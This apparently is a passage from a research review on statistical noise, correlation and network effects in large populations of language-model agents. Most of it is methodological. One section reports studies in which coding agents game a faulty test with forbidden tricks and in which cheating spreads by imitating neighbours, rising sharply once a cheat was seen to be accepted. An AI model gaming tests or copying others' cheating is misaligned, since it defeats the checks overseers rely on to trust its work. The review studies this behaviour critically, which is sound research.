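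Debate experiments need similar care, because agents can agree often without being correlated. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that the answers of 30 debating copies of one model were about as varied as those of 1.2 independent agents on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic problems. But on the multiple-choice questions, pairwise agreement was already about 0.97 before the copies communicated. If each agent independently gives the same answer 97 percent of the time, about 94 percent of pairs will agree even though ρ is zero.

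Raw correlations are also hard to compare. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) shows that the largest possible correlation between two models depends on how accurate they are. For accuracies of 90 and 60 percent, the maximum is 0.41, which occurs when the weaker model is right only on questions the stronger one also gets right.

The best evidence that copies sample independently comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests of 13 open models in teams of up to 30. They estimated how often each model gave each answer to a question, then predicted the accuracy of team votes assuming that copies answer independently. The predictions were within half a percentage point of the actual accuracy on average. This rules out strong correlation, but the tests could easily miss a correlation of ρ = 0.01, which raises the variance of a 30-agent team by only 29 percent. In a population of 1,000, the same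 ρ would multiply the variance by eleven. Flint and colleagues' naming-game simulations provide no evidence of independence because they assume it by drawing each answer separately from a table.

Correlation across questions does matter if the questions arrive at random. Trading agents that face a new event every day will misjudge some events together, so their average will fluctuate however many agents there are. To detect correlation in a population that repeatedly faces the same choice, such as which word to use, a researcher would have to restart it many times from the same state and record the share of agents choosing A each time. With 1,000 agents, a few dozen runs would be enough to detect ρ = 0.01, but ρ = 0.0001 would take roughly 800.

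### Who observes whom

Agents can also receive different information depending on their place in the population. Itkin (2026) classifies simulations by what each agent observes and predicts how the error from replacing the population with a single average agent changes with N.

If all agents react to the same population-wide figure, such as an inflation rate, the error falls as 1/√N. If each community has its own feed, everyone in a community receives the same distortion, so adding members doesn't average it out. The error then stops falling as N grows and depends on the number of communities instead. In the formula for groups, the distortions have ρ_W = 1 and ρ_B = 0, so 1,000 agents in ten communities count as ten independent agents. If agents see only their neighbours, the error depends on how many neighbours they have, and may stay constant or grow with N.

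Itkin tested the first two cases on formulas fitted to DeepSeek's decisions in a simulated economy. All the predictions held for decisions about how much to consume. For decisions about whether to work, the error stayed at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 agents, even when each agent had its own independent distortion. DeepSeek's response to the signal was strongly curved for these decisions, so the average response differed from the response to the average signal. This error is in the averaged equation itself, so adding agents cannot remove it. The main predictions for shared and community feeds also held for 12 of 13 sets of decisions from models by five developers.

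The design of a platform can therefore determine whether averaging works. Itkin examined OASIS, a simulated social network with two ways of recommending posts. In large populations, the error almost vanished when everyone saw a single list of popular posts, but not when each community had a separate feed. Of the errors in this classification, only the part that shrinks as 1/√N is finite-number noise. If the population-wide figure fluctuates at random, the mean-field equation becomes random too, as it does with common noise.

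### Network shape and the spread of cheating

For some models, the shape of the network hardly affects the agents' final opinions. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters changed their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's opinion. Dhayalkar then placed 12 real agents on rings, stars and other networks, and simulated 10,000 agents using the measured responses. In the large simulations, network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average confidence. Among the real agents, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

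The cause is a shared bias that shifts the average opinion slightly in each exchange, and these shifts accumulate over 30 rounds. For four of the eight models, the simulated populations ended up believing false claims. But the paper's title overstates the contrast with classical theory. In that theory, when agents average their opinions with equal mutual influence, the final average equals the starting average on any connected network, and connectivity affects only how quickly they agree. The simulations depart from the theory because their average drifts.

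Dhayalkar's experiments also contain little of the noise that matters here. Dhayalkar reads an agent's confidence directly from the model's probabilities instead of sampling an answer, so chance enters mainly through the starting opinions and who meets whom. The experiments use only two population sizes, one with real agents and the other with simulated ones, so a difference between the two could come from the simulation rather than from population size.

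Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built 12 networks of 256 real agents, each with six neighbours, to study cheating. The agents were given programming problems in which one test was wrong, so only forbidden tricks could pass it. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The remaining 191 could see their neighbours' code from the previous round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

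On the first problem, 11 percent of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, rising to 30 percent three rounds later. Eleven percent is about 21 agents per network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheating must have started elsewhere. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when they saw no earlier work. This suggests that seeing honest teammates fail can lead agents to start cheating in many places at once. On the second problem, only the planted agents cheated.

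The gap between 44 and 2 percent may partly reflect such differences between problems, since a problem that encourages cheating produces both more cheaters and more agents with cheating neighbours. Vaid's controlled experiments are stronger evidence of imitation. Cheating by GPT-4.1 agents rose from 9 to 86 percent when the record showed that one teammate's cheat had been accepted.

Network shape had an uncertain effect here too. Cheating reached 34 percent of agents in networks with random links and 26 percent in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another, but Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect a difference.

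None of this tests finite-number noise, because every network had 256 agents. Vaid also compared teams of 7 and 256, but those agents saw either no earlier work or only planted work, so cheating could not spread among them. Live teams of 4 and 16 in another experiment did share their work, but a larger team also gave each agent a longer record to read, which could change its response. The 12 networks were divided among several conditions, which left too few repeats to measure how much the outcome varies by chance. A direct test would vary the network size while keeping six neighbours and the same problem, and check whether the final share of cheaters varies less from run to run in larger networks.
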